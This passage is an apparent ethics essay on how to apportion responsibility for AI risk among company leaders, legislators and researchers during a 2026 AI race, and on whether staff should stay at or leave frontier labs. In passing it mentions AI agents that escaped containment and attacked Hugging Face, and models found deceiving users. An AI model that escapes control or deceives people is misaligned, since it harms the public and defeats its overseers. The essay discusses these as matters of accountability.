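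His alternative is to ask about each person separately. Someone is responsible for an outcome if what they did, or failed to do, was one of its causes and they didn't act in ignorance or under compulsion. They don't have to be the nearest cause. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) gives the example of an oil spill. An executive may have contributed less than the workers on the rig, but still be one of the most important causes if he neglected his duty.

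Thompson also considers the excuse that someone else would have done it. If that excuse cleared one person, it would also clear every possible replacement, and nobody would be responsible. He therefore counts an action as a cause if the outcome would have required it had nobody else been ready to do the same thing. This rules out replaceability as an excuse, but it does not refute the lesser-evil claim.

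Describing the outcome narrowly makes responsibility easier to assign. Perhaps nobody is responsible for "the AI race", but particular people at OpenAI decided how to contain the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. By Thompson's standard, their superiors share the blame, even if they didn't foresee that attack, if they should have known that such mistakes were likely when staff have strong reasons to hurry.

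Even so, he thinks a disaster can be far larger than anything its contributors can fairly be blamed for individually. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that philosophers are too quick to find such gaps between harm and blame. With AI, the gap is smaller if we blame people for the risk they chose to impose, which they could control, rather than for every death that might follow.

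### Why the shares needn't add up to 100 percent

Holding one person responsible for an outcome doesn't leave less responsibility for the others, though people often talk as if each outcome came with a fixed amount. In Parfit's example, two gunmen shoot the same victim, and either shot alone would have been fatal. Each gunman is as responsible as if the other hadn't fired.

The case changes if it took both bullets to kill the victim. Each man then did only part of what caused the death, and some philosophers think each is less responsible. Others, such as Michael Zimmerman, think neither is less responsible even then, because every killing depends partly on circumstances outside the killer's control.

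If OpenAI and Anthropic each built a system that could cause a catastrophe by itself, they would be like the gunmen in the original case, and neither could claim to bear only half the blame. A chip maker and an AI company are more like the men with the tough victim, since neither can produce a frontier model alone. In both cases, blaming Trump for refusing to regulate doesn't excuse Altman.

Compensation, unlike blame, has to add up to a fixed total. A court might order one company to pay 60 percent of the damages and another 40 percent, and still think both behaved equally badly.

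### Four tests, and two uses for them

Thompson's conditions can be turned into four tests:

1. Contribution: how much did this person add to the danger, or fail to remove when it was their job to?
2. Knowledge: what did they know, and what should they have found out?
3. Power: what could they have done differently?
4. Cost: what would it have cost them, and other people?

The knowledge test is stricter than it looks, because deliberate or negligent ignorance is no excuse. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a dispute of this kind from December. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress he had been unaware that a company called Megaspeed was diverting Nvidia chips to China. Representative Brian Mast accused him of "very willful blindness". Huang has an excuse if he couldn't reasonably have found out, but not if he avoided finding out. The hearings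 didn't settle which was true.

All four tests help to assign blame for the past. Present duties depend mainly on power and cost, so someone who did nothing wrong can still have a heavy duty. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, as Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. A new member won't be to blame for what Congress failed to do in 2026, but will share the power to correct it. Hassabis, by contrast, no longer runs Google DeepMind from day to day, so he has less power over its pace, but he is still answerable for the years when he did.

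Reformers sometimes avoid blaming anyone. The commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001 chose not to judge individuals, and one of its chairmen later said that naming them would have blown the commission apart. Thompson thinks this was a mistake, because nobody can tell which failures came from the system without knowing which came from people. He would also appoint particular people to watch for faults in an organisation's structure, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. These monitors must be independent and well informed, but inside knowledge often comes from friendships with insiders, which can compromise independence. METR's evaluators at Anthropic will have the same difficulty.

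### Applying the tests to the autumn of 2026

| Who | Contribution | Knowledge | Power to act otherwise | Cost of doing so |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chief executives | Set budgets, pace and release dates | Very high; several warned the public in September | High within their companies | Revenue, and perhaps the lead |
| Boards | Approve plans; appoint and dismiss chief executives | High, if they ask for the evidence | High on paper, lower if staff and investors revolt | Their seats, or a fall in the company's value |
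| Research staff | Build the models and the safeguards | Highest on technical matters | Low alone, high together | Pay, shares and inside influence |
| Investors | Pay for the computing power | Moderate; Anthropic warned them of conflicts between safety and profit | Low for small shareholders, high for major backers | Low for anyone who can sell |
| Chip and cloud suppliers | Provide computing power that no frontier company can do without | High on the scale of training, lower on the models' behaviour | High, because there are few of them | Very large sales |
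| Legislators | Left the United States without a federal law on frontier AI | Rising, after the July attack and public resignations | High together, low alone | Political capital, and fear of helping China |
| Heads of government | Set national policy | High; they can question anyone | Highest | Political capital, and the risk that a rival country won't follow |

By the criteria in this table, chief executives bear heavy responsibility because they contributed greatly to the danger, understood it and could have reduced it. Events in November also provide some evidence of what a company may have to give up to reduce the danger. Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to better protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*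 (2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay. Dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were due to follow.

Investors didn't obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. *Страх от загуба на контрол* reports that the company's shares rose 5 percent on the day it announced the delay, and that before its listing it had repeatedly told investors it would have to balance safety against commercial interests. Share prices move for many reasons, and investors might have reacted worse to a longer delay. In September, shares had fallen on talk of an industry-wide slowdown, which could reduce demand for chips and data centres (The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’: Trump dismisses AI danger warnings as a hoax* (2026)).

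A House committee approved eleven AI bills in July, but by 17 September none had reached a vote of the full House, as Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, was waiting for a hearing in another committee. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it with the Democrat Lori Trahan, called the process "frustratingly slow". The House then left Washington until after the November elections. Obernolte and Trahan did roughly what two members can do, so leaders like Johnson, who influence what the House votes on and when, bear more of the blame for the delay.

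President Trump had more power than anyone else in the table, and in September he refused to use it to slow AI down. He wrote that the only control AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres*. Anyone who claims to be the safeguard accepts responsibility for whether it works. His best defence is that China would have overtaken a slower America, but that doesn't explain why he called the danger a hoax, and later that month he agreed to talks with China about AI's risks.

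Trump also owns shares in companies that gain from AI. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* reports that his 2026 disclosures list millions of dollars in share purchases in Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet and others. Neither these holdings nor Amodei's fortune proves that its owner is insincere. Trump's record after September was more mixed than his posts. He signed the White House Accord, and the task force he created gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, as Hashim and colleagues report.

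### Whether competitive pressure excuses the leaders

Bengio has made the strongest case that competitive pressure doesn't relieve AI companies of responsibility. At the UN Security Council in September, he called the race "the product of choices" by the companies themselves. He said they claim they would slow down if they could, and answered, "They can." Altman told the same meeting that "we have a choice in front of us". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) quotes that line and writes that the chief executives don't act like leaders who truly believe they have a choice. He accepts that shareholders, profit and rivals constrain them, but rejects the argument that each company must win the race because only it can be trusted.

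Altman could reasonably reply that "we" means governments and companies together, and that a group can have a choice that no single member has, as in Parfit's cases. So he can tell the Security Council that humanity has a choice and also say, without contradiction, that OpenAI can't stop the race by itself.

But that reply covers only the choice to end the race. Each company can still decide how carefully to compete, as OpenAI did when it paused work in September and Anthropic did when it postponed training. Both decisions support Bengio's claim that the companies can slow down. They are also partial evidence against his charge that their leaders don't act as if they could, though Anthropic announced its delay almost eight weeks after he made that charge.

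Thompson advises against taking officials literally when they say they had no choice. They usually mean that they didn't choose their options, like a ship's captain in a storm who must either throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain is still responsible for the decision. Oil regulators may have had to permit risky deepwater drilling, but they could have made companies spend more on safety to match the risk. By the same reasoning, a leader who can't leave the AI race is still responsible for how much safety work the company does.

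One of Anthropic's plans roughly shows how much competitive pressure matters. Amodei wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build later ones. Anthropic itself plans to try a wait of 14 days, according to InfoCom. Amodei could fairly say that a longer wait is practical only if rivals must wait too, but that would mean the public loses at least 46 days of caution with each such model because of competition.

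The excuse is weaker still at Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, where outside shareholders can't outvote the people in charge, so leaders there can't blame shareholders for much. The leaders also helped create the pressure they complain of, which weakens the excuse further. Courts generally refuse a defence of duress to someone who joined a violent gang and then committed a crime under its threats, because that person could have foreseen the threats. Amodei knew there was a race when he founded Anthropic. He says he joined it to make it safer, but that argument has to succeed as a justification rather than an excuse.

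Altman has ruled out competition as a complete excuse, writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". Pressure therefore reduces blame without removing it. It greatly reduces a leader's blame for not closing the company, but barely reduces the blame for giving a safety team too few chips.

### Asking for laws while continuing to build

Leaders often answer critics by pointing out that they have asked for regulation. This is a good answer to one complaint, since only a law or an agreement can bind rivals, and a company can do little more than argue for such a law. How good the answer is depends on what the company asks for, especially in private.

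In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) had signed a letter to Senate leaders with Consumer Reports, the Future of Life Institute and other campaign groups. At a minimum, they wanted the government to set binding safety standards, require independent audits, and let states pass stronger laws.

A month later, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that outside evaluators would assess each company, but would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

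To block a dangerous model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would give no special weight to the judgement of the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model could harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode noticed that the court was not required to consider the harm of allowing the model. The department could never set standards for what makes a model safe, and states could not suspend a model because of catastrophic risk.

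Hashim thinks the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. He also offers an explanation other than greed: the Trump administration had already targeted Anthropic, so the company feared giving the government more power over it. That fear was reasonable, but it would lead any company to prefer weak regulators. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the part on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

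Six weeks after the leak, Amodei published much stronger principles. By December, three serious bills were also before Congress or in draft. They compare with the campaigners' minimum like this:

| Proposal | Binding safety standards | Compulsory outside audits | States may go further |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's draft, October | No | Yes, but evaluators certify themselves | Mostly no |
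| Amodei's principles, November | Yes, with power to block training | Yes, by the government or licensed evaluators | Yes, in most areas |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | No | Yes | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Yes, with approval before release | Yes | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Yes, with possible limits on the growth of capabilities | Yes, by government evaluators inside companies | Yes |

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three bills. It would let the government effectively ban fully automated AI research, and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to outsiders. But most of its measures would start only after 18 months, and it had one Republican supporter. Representative Greg Casar thinks even this approach is too weak and wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

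The obvious test of Amodei's sincerity is whether Anthropic's lobbyists now push for a bill as strong as his essay calls for. In June, he wrote that the measures Anthropic had supported until then were "not enough", but "felt like all that was possible". A company can defend modest requests on those grounds when lawmakers won't listen, but the defence is much weaker for October, when several members of Congress were already asking for more than Anthropic was.

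Even sincere lobbying for regulation fulfills a company's responsibility only for what it can't do alone. The Indian Express quotes Amodei as saying that laws take time and that companies should set standards together in the meantime. Asking for regulation doesn't entitle a company to act without restraint until the law passes.

### Whether good motives count if the outcome is bad

A person's motives affect how much to blame them and how far to trust them, but don't settle whether building frontier AI is right, because a sincere person can still impose an unacceptable risk. Alberto thinks Amodei is mostly honest, and points out that Amodei called for safety rules long before he could influence them. Alberto also argues that someone with investors to satisfy can still care about other things.

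But sincerity is a low standard, as Bengio's own experience shows. He meant well, yet for years he played down colleagues' warnings about AI because, he says, he believed what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. A better test is whether a leader looks for evidence against their own plan and gives power to people who might find it.

A harder problem is that outcomes depend partly on luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel compared two equally careless drivers, one of whom kills a child who runs into the road. Most people blame that driver more, although the two differ only in luck. Philosophers call it moral luck when the praise or blame someone gets depends on things they couldn't control.

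Bernard Williams thought luck could sometimes even decide whether a choice was justified. He imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the tropics. Only success could justify the choice, and the painter can't know beforehand whether he will succeed. AI founders may hope their choice will be justified in a similar way if AI cures cancer and nobody dies. But Williams accepted that the painter's family might still have a complaint even if the paintings were great. People whom a company endangered without asking them would have one too.

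A good outcome is weak evidence that a leader was careful. Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful leader's project has a 2 percent chance of catastrophe and a reckless leader's has a 20 percent chance, and that an observer initially thinks a leader is equally likely to be either. If no catastrophe happens, the chance that the leader was careful rises only to 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.80), or about 55 percent, because most reckless projects would also avoid catastrophe.

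If frontier AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to hold its leaders responsible. Judging them is therefore useful only before the outcome, and should be based on the risk they are taking and what they know about it. A leader who says that history will decide is asking for a judgement that people could make only if humanity had survived.

### The charge of hypocrisy

Umoh (2026), in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous*, charges that the leaders fear a race they are trying to win. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that in September Amodei repeated the diagnosis of Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher who had just resigned in protest, but that Amodei didn't commit the company to slowing down alone. A Philadelphia Inquirer editorial, which appears in The Korea Times as *America needs responsible leadership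 on AI development. It has Trump instead*, argues that if the danger is as real as the developers say, nothing prevents them from slowing down.

The leaders' conduct does not show that AI is safe or that their warnings are false. A doctor who smokes may still be right that smoking kills. But the warnings are not proven just because they come from insiders.

The leaders' conduct is better evidence of whether they believe what they say. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. He meant to discredit the AI leaders, but a warning is usually more believable when it could hurt the speaker's business. Some critics suspect that the leaders want rules that would keep out smaller competitors. That motive would explain support for expensive audits better than support for a limit on how fast the leading companies may improve their own models.

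Warning about frontier AI while building it is inconsistent only if the warning implies that the speaker should stop. Amodei denies that it does, because he thinks a careful builder makes the outcome safer. If someone who believes this turns out to be wrong, they have shown bad judgement rather than hypocrisy.

The charge of hypocrisy is more convincing on smaller matters. A leader who calls it reckless to build too fast while his own company is accelerating should explain why its speed isn't too fast. Anthropic's decision to postpone training partly answers the charge and makes Infobae's complaint less true than it was in September. Still, both Anthropic and OpenAI have continued to release frontier models through the autumn. Many philosophers think hypocrites lose the standing to blame others for the same fault, even when the accusation is accurate. A chief executive who has not slowed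 down is therefore in a poor position to criticise rivals for racing, though a regulator or a citizen could make the same criticism.

### What the leaders owe

What someone thinks leaders should do depends on their view of the technology:

| View | Candour | Restraint | Outside control | Readiness to stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A careful company should build | Publish risk estimates and bad results | Slow down when safety work falls behind | Let outsiders check that the company is careful | Name in advance the risk that would make it stop |
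| Everyone should halt | Say that the work shouldn't continue | Stop making models more capable | Support a ban and help to enforce it | Stop now, and help others to |
| Present harms come first | Disclose data sources, labour conditions and harm to users | Hold back products that hurt people | Accept permits, liability and compensation | Withdraw harmful products |
| Speed saves lives | Exaggerate neither the benefits nor the risks | Delay only if it removes more harm than it causes | Accept rules that don't block useful work | Stop only on strong evidence of danger |

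Candour is the least controversial of these duties, because every view depends on facts that the companies hold. It includes telling legislators in private what the company tells the public. Anthropic fell short of this duty in October if its draft bill required less than its leaders thought necessary.

People disagree most about outside control of AI companies. Supporters of fast development fear that a regulator will block cures, while those who want a halt fear that it will approve nearly everything. But leaders who say competition leaves them no choice have a special reason to accept outside control, since a binding limit on every company would remove that pressure. If they oppose such a limit, they should stop using competition as an excuse.

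A company has to prepare in advance to be able to stop. If it has promised hundreds of billions of dollars for computing power and can pay only if its sales keep growing, it has made stopping much more expensive than it needed to be. Its leaders chose those contracts, so they can't use the full expense as an excuse for not stopping. Directors could require new contracts to let the company delay payment during a safety pause, and could ask how many months it would survive without releasing a new model.

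## Deciding whether to work at a frontier company

Most staff at a frontier company control little besides their own labour, whereas directors can renegotiate its contracts. A researcher with an offer can accept or refuse it, and one who already works there can stay, leave quietly, or leave and say why. The choice depends partly on the job, because making models more capable has different effects from testing whether they are dangerous.

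### George the chemist

Bernard Williams's *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), which introduced the case of Jim and the villagers, also describes George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry. His health is poor, he can't find work, and his wife's job keeps her away from their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist says the research will go ahead whatever George does, and that the other candidate has no scruples and would pursue it with more zeal.

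A utilitarian should easily conclude that George ought to take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thinks that answer is wrong, or at least much too quick. Under utilitarianism, George is as responsible for what the zealous chemist would do as for his own actions. Williams objects that people build their lives around certain commitments. He calls it an attack on George's integrity to require him to drop his commitments whenever other people's plans make that the most useful thing to do, because his actions would then no longer express anything he believes.

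So integrity gives George a reason to care especially about what he himself does, and isn't just another benefit to weigh. The usual reply is that this is self-indulgent, because George protects his conscience and leaves the future victims to the zealous chemist. The reply has some force, since the victims' lives matter more than George's self-respect. But someone who will do any work as long as a worse person would otherwise take the job has no commitments left for an employer to respect.

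A researcher who trains larger models but thinks doing so is reckless is in much the same position as George. A researcher who looks for deception in those models is in a different position, because she believes in her daily work even if she dislikes the company's direction. Another difference is that her likely replacement might care less about safety, whereas George's would be more zealous about weapons.

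### Reasons to stay and reasons to leave

The best reason to stay is access to the strongest models. Safety researchers learn most from these, and staff can examine them months before the public sees them. Outside evaluators see only what the company agrees to show. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind says he would leave if he didn't believe that his work directly lowered the risk, according to Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. He was speaking in the videos at frominside.ai, which the nonprofit Palisade Research published in autumn 2026.

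Staff can also argue with executives. After the summer's incidents, some urged their executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*. If everyone who worries about catastrophe resigns, only people who don't worry about it will be left to make such arguments.

However, a safety researcher lends the company her reputation as well as her skill. A respected safety team helps the company recruit, raise money and reassure legislators, even if the company's leaders ignore the team's advice. Working there may also distort her judgement. In the frominside.ai videos, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. Fortune (2026) reports that Bengio thinks competition pushes companies towards a flattering picture of their own work.

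Bengio's open letter of 8 October asks people who put safety first to leave frontier companies. He doesn't condemn those who stay, and he grants that they have "real reasons to continue", above all that staff have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks the companies' safety efforts aren't slowing the race enough, and that these efforts sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship.

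Bengio is also recruiting for LawZero, a nonprofit he founded in Montreal that tries to build AI that is safe by design. He writes that it lacks time and "people like you". Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it. LawZero is a serious alternative employer, though small beside companies that spend hundreds of billions on computing power. The letter is most persuasive to someone whose work would transfer easily, and least to someone who needs to study a frontier model from the inside.

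Other researchers have taken a middle course by joining METR. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team for it in late August. *'AI Has The Potential To Kill Us All'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for METR in September and turned down Anthropic and OpenAI. Since METR now has people working inside Anthropic, researchers can leave a company and still have some insight into its models.

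### What staff said in 2026

The year's resignations began before the summer, and not all of them were about extinction. In February, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left citing pressure to set aside what matters most. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week because she feared that advertising in ChatGPT would lead the company to exploit what users had confided, according to Tech Brew (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski left OpenAI amid its deal with the Pentagon, Gizmodo reports.

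The statements from September and October were mostly about losing control of AI:

| Who | Work | Choice | Main claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jacob Coxon | Pretraining, at OpenAI and then Anthropic | Left 8 September and spoke | Neither company is acting responsibly |
| Evan Hubinger | Alignment science, Anthropic | Stayed and spoke | Coxon is right about the danger; Anthropic is trying its best |
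| Samuel Marks | Oversight research, Anthropic | Stayed and spoke | The more senior the employee, the more worried |
| Bilal Chughtai | Safety research, Google DeepMind | Left and spoke | Capabilities are improving much faster than alignment |
| David Robinson | Safety reports, OpenAI | Left and spoke, 3 October | Launching first and fixing later guarantees failures |

Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in the year because of Anthropic's reputation for safety, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes him as writing that many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed what is at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic have, but they believe nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first. He asked whether his colleagues should keep their heads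 down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", but didn't tell all of them to resign.

Chughtai gave almost the same reasons, and Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post* notes that he too thought the companies could still coordinate. But anyone who counts consequences should judge the two departures differently, because the men did different work. Coxon made Anthropic's models more capable through pretraining, the first and largest stage of making a model. A friend had once tried to talk him out of that work because it might be dangerous. Chughtai, by contrast, tried to make Google's models safe.

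Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches and helped write the framework OpenAI uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release, objected to the company's method. Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation* sets out his argument that releasing systems and strengthening the safeguards when problems appear makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow with the models. He wants AI companies to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with spare layers of protection and slower planning, and thinks the incentive to do so must come from outside. OpenAI answered that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. The company's answer has some support, since it had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra five days before Robinson's essay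 appeared, but Robinson argues that problems shouldn't get that far.

### How much testimony can show

Insiders are good witnesses to what they saw and to what their colleagues believe. Coxon wrote that executives soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. Outsiders can't check that, but other insiders could have denied it, and Hubinger and Marks confirmed a good part of his account while still working at Anthropic. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, quotes Marks as saying that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", which is a technical judgement within his own field. Insiders' testimony is weaker evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, because nobody has seen one.

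Giving up money to resign is evidence of sincerity. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that Coxon left two months before his shares were due to vest. The Chinese news site Ifeng reports that critics of the resignations have asked for a rule requiring everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. That request seems fair, and it seems equally fair to ask the same of people who stay.

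Other details that critics treat as damning matter less, because having help with publicity doesn't make a claim false. Robinson hired a public relations firm and said so. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that Coxon decided alone, then took advice from people in AI safety groups, who amplified what he said.

Selection bias is a bigger problem. Palisade filmed 22 interviews for frominside.ai and had published 12 when Smartmania wrote about them. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree, and that members of safety teams are over-represented. One interviewee, Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Viewers can learn from the series why he thinks so, but not how many of his former colleagues agree.

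Resignations are also a biased sample of researchers' views. Suppose, with invented figures, that 3,000 researchers work on frontier models and 2 percent find the danger intolerable. If those 60 resigned one a week, the public would read a new warning every week for more than a year, even though 98 percent of researchers had stayed. The warnings wouldn't be independent either, since many of these researchers read the same books and go to the same parties. But the silence of those who stay is biased evidence too, because people with unvested shares have a reason to say nothing and the most worried people may never have applied.

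A survey is better evidence, if enough people answer it. In December 2024, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was. The 1,489 who answered that question gave an average chance of 18 percent and a median of 10 percent, but only about a tenth of those invited took part in the survey. A company could get a higher response rate from its own staff. Anthropic could easily test Marks's claim that worry rises with seniority by running an anonymous poll, and it could publish the result.

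### When safety work makes things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that a safety researcher's own work can do harm. They compare it to giving chalk to a climber who is certain to fall. She asks for the chalk when she is four feet up. It would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her means that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

The version for AI has four premises. A serious failure, defined as one that directly kills at least 10,000 people, will happen eventually. The more powerful AI is at the first such failure, the worse the result. Safety work postpones that failure, so AI is more powerful by then. Nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. The conclusion is that people shouldn't do safety work.

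An optimist denies that failure is certain. Suppose, for illustration, that without safety work AI will certainly fail early and kill a million people. Safety work halves the chance of failure, but any failure would now kill ten million. The expected death toll rises from one million to five million, and safety work would have to cut the chance of failure below 10 percent to bring the toll under one million. Safety therefore has to improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it can, because safety depends on fallible people and has to be almost perfect, while causing damage requires no precision. Even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, an unlucky fluctuation would eventually let danger get ahead.

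Another reply is that a serious failure would teach people enough to prevent the next one. They answer that the same reasoning applies to every later climb. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports them, because the companies' leaders learned from it even though it killed nobody.

They take more seriously the reply that one should look beyond the first failure. If a terrorist plans to destroy a village, a town and a city, and only the village can be saved, it is right to save it, even though the first attack will then be bigger. They answer that an AI catastrophe, unlike the terrorist's later attacks, isn't certain, and that AI which looks safe attracts money, which could bring the catastrophe forward.

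They also think measures that limit the damage from a failure face the same obstacles as prevention, but they concede that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage. These are like handles fixed to the cliff, which help the climber up and give her something to grab when she slips, so climbing higher needn't leave her worse off.

The argument that safety work makes an eventual failure worse, by helping companies build more powerful AI, has a limit that the paper mentions only in a footnote. Once an uncontrolled system could kill everyone, safety work can hardly make a failure worse. Before that point, the argument applies more strongly to some jobs than to others. Training a model to stop deceiving its users, so that the company can release it, helps the company continue toward more powerful systems. Testing a model and finding that it deceives people can have the opposite effect,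 as it did when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, but only if someone is willing to cancel the model because of the results.

### The physicist who left the bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist working in Liverpool, began research on an atomic bomb in 1939 because he feared that Germany would build one. He thought the only defence was for Germany's enemies to have one too. At Los Alamos in March 1944 he heard Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the American project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up on their bomb. He asked to leave, and went on Christmas Eve.

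His departure didn't slow the project, which tested a bomb less than seven months later. Security officers had accused him of spying, and he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving, so his departure didn't serve as a warning to anyone either. He had much more influence afterwards through the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize.

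In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled why others stayed. Some wanted to see whether the physics worked, some thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Many had joined for the same reason as Rotblat, but found another reason to stay when that one no longer applied.

Staff at frontier companies could do the same with the reason "someone less careful would get there first". That is harder to check than whether Germany was building a bomb, because no single piece of news will show that every rival has become careful. So anyone who joins for that reason has to decide at the start what would count as evidence that it no longer holds.

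### What earlier departures and petitions achieved

Some of the people who left OpenAI around the end of 2020 founded Anthropic, a rival company, and another, Paul Christiano, founded the group that became METR. Neither organization made OpenAI stop building frontier AI, and whether the departures made the world safer depends mostly on whether Anthropic has made it safer.

Those who left OpenAI in 2024 achieved less at first. Fortune (2024) reports that at least eight people followed Sutskever and Leike in resigning, including the co-founder John Schulman. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, and Sutskever founded another company to build superintelligence, so much of the skill that OpenAI lost went to its competitors. The resignations didn't get the safety team the computing power it had been promised, but they helped the public learn that the team hadn't received it.

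In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI research. Nolan writes that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response, but on 28 August OpenAI began training a model much more powerful than any it had released. OpenAI's staff had far more influence in November 2023, when they helped bring Altman back by threatening to take jobs at Microsoft, but staff who want a slower pace have no comparable offer.

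Amodei published his call for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. Lambert (2026), in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, thinks timing explains most of the resignation's reach. Many researchers had said similar things to little effect, but by September the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's mathematical results had made the public ready to listen. Someone deciding whether to speak out therefore can't expect the same response, and most who followed Coxon didn't receive it.

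Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were still arguing in late November, according to Wright (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders*. Some wanted all new training to stop, while others were confident that people would always be able to control the models. Anthropic announced its training delay soon afterwards, but nobody has shown that the staff caused it.

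### What staff may say

Until 2024, OpenAI threatened to take back shares that departing employees had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that April, refused to sign, and Vox published the terms in May. OpenAI then said it wouldn't take back anyone's vested shares, and released most former staff from the promise. Anthropic had put similar clauses in some severance agreements, and said in July that it wouldn't enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

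Coxon rejects the label of whistleblower because he revealed no secrets. He needed to be free of a contractual promise to stay silent. Someone who wants to hand over confidential evidence needs protection from dismissal and lawsuits, which the law only partly provides.

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report a danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do a billion dollars of damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. The protection doesn't cover giving documents to a newspaper, and it applies only to staff whose job is to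 assess or manage safety risks, so a pretraining researcher like Coxon would probably fall outside it.

In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. British law protects workers who report dangers to health or safety, though the conditions are much stricter if they go to the press. In 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley proposed federal whistleblower protection for AI workers in the United States, but the country still has no federal law on frontier AI.

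These limits had practical consequences in October, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, formerly OpenAI's chief futurist, accepted that safety researchers can't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he objected that OpenAI hadn't said what kind of information was involved, and without that, nobody outside the company can tell whether it dismissed them for leaking secrets or for warning about risks.

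### A worked decision

Suppose Nadia tests models for deception at a frontier company and has an offer from an outside evaluator. She guesses that in the next year she has a 10 percent chance of finding a serious flaw that her replacement would miss, and that the company's leaders act on about half of such findings. That gives her a 5 percent chance of preventing something bad. At the evaluator she would see less, so she guesses her chance of finding such a flaw would be only 4 percent, but that companies act on 90 percent of what the evaluator publishes. That gives her a 3.6 percent chance, so she stays at the company.

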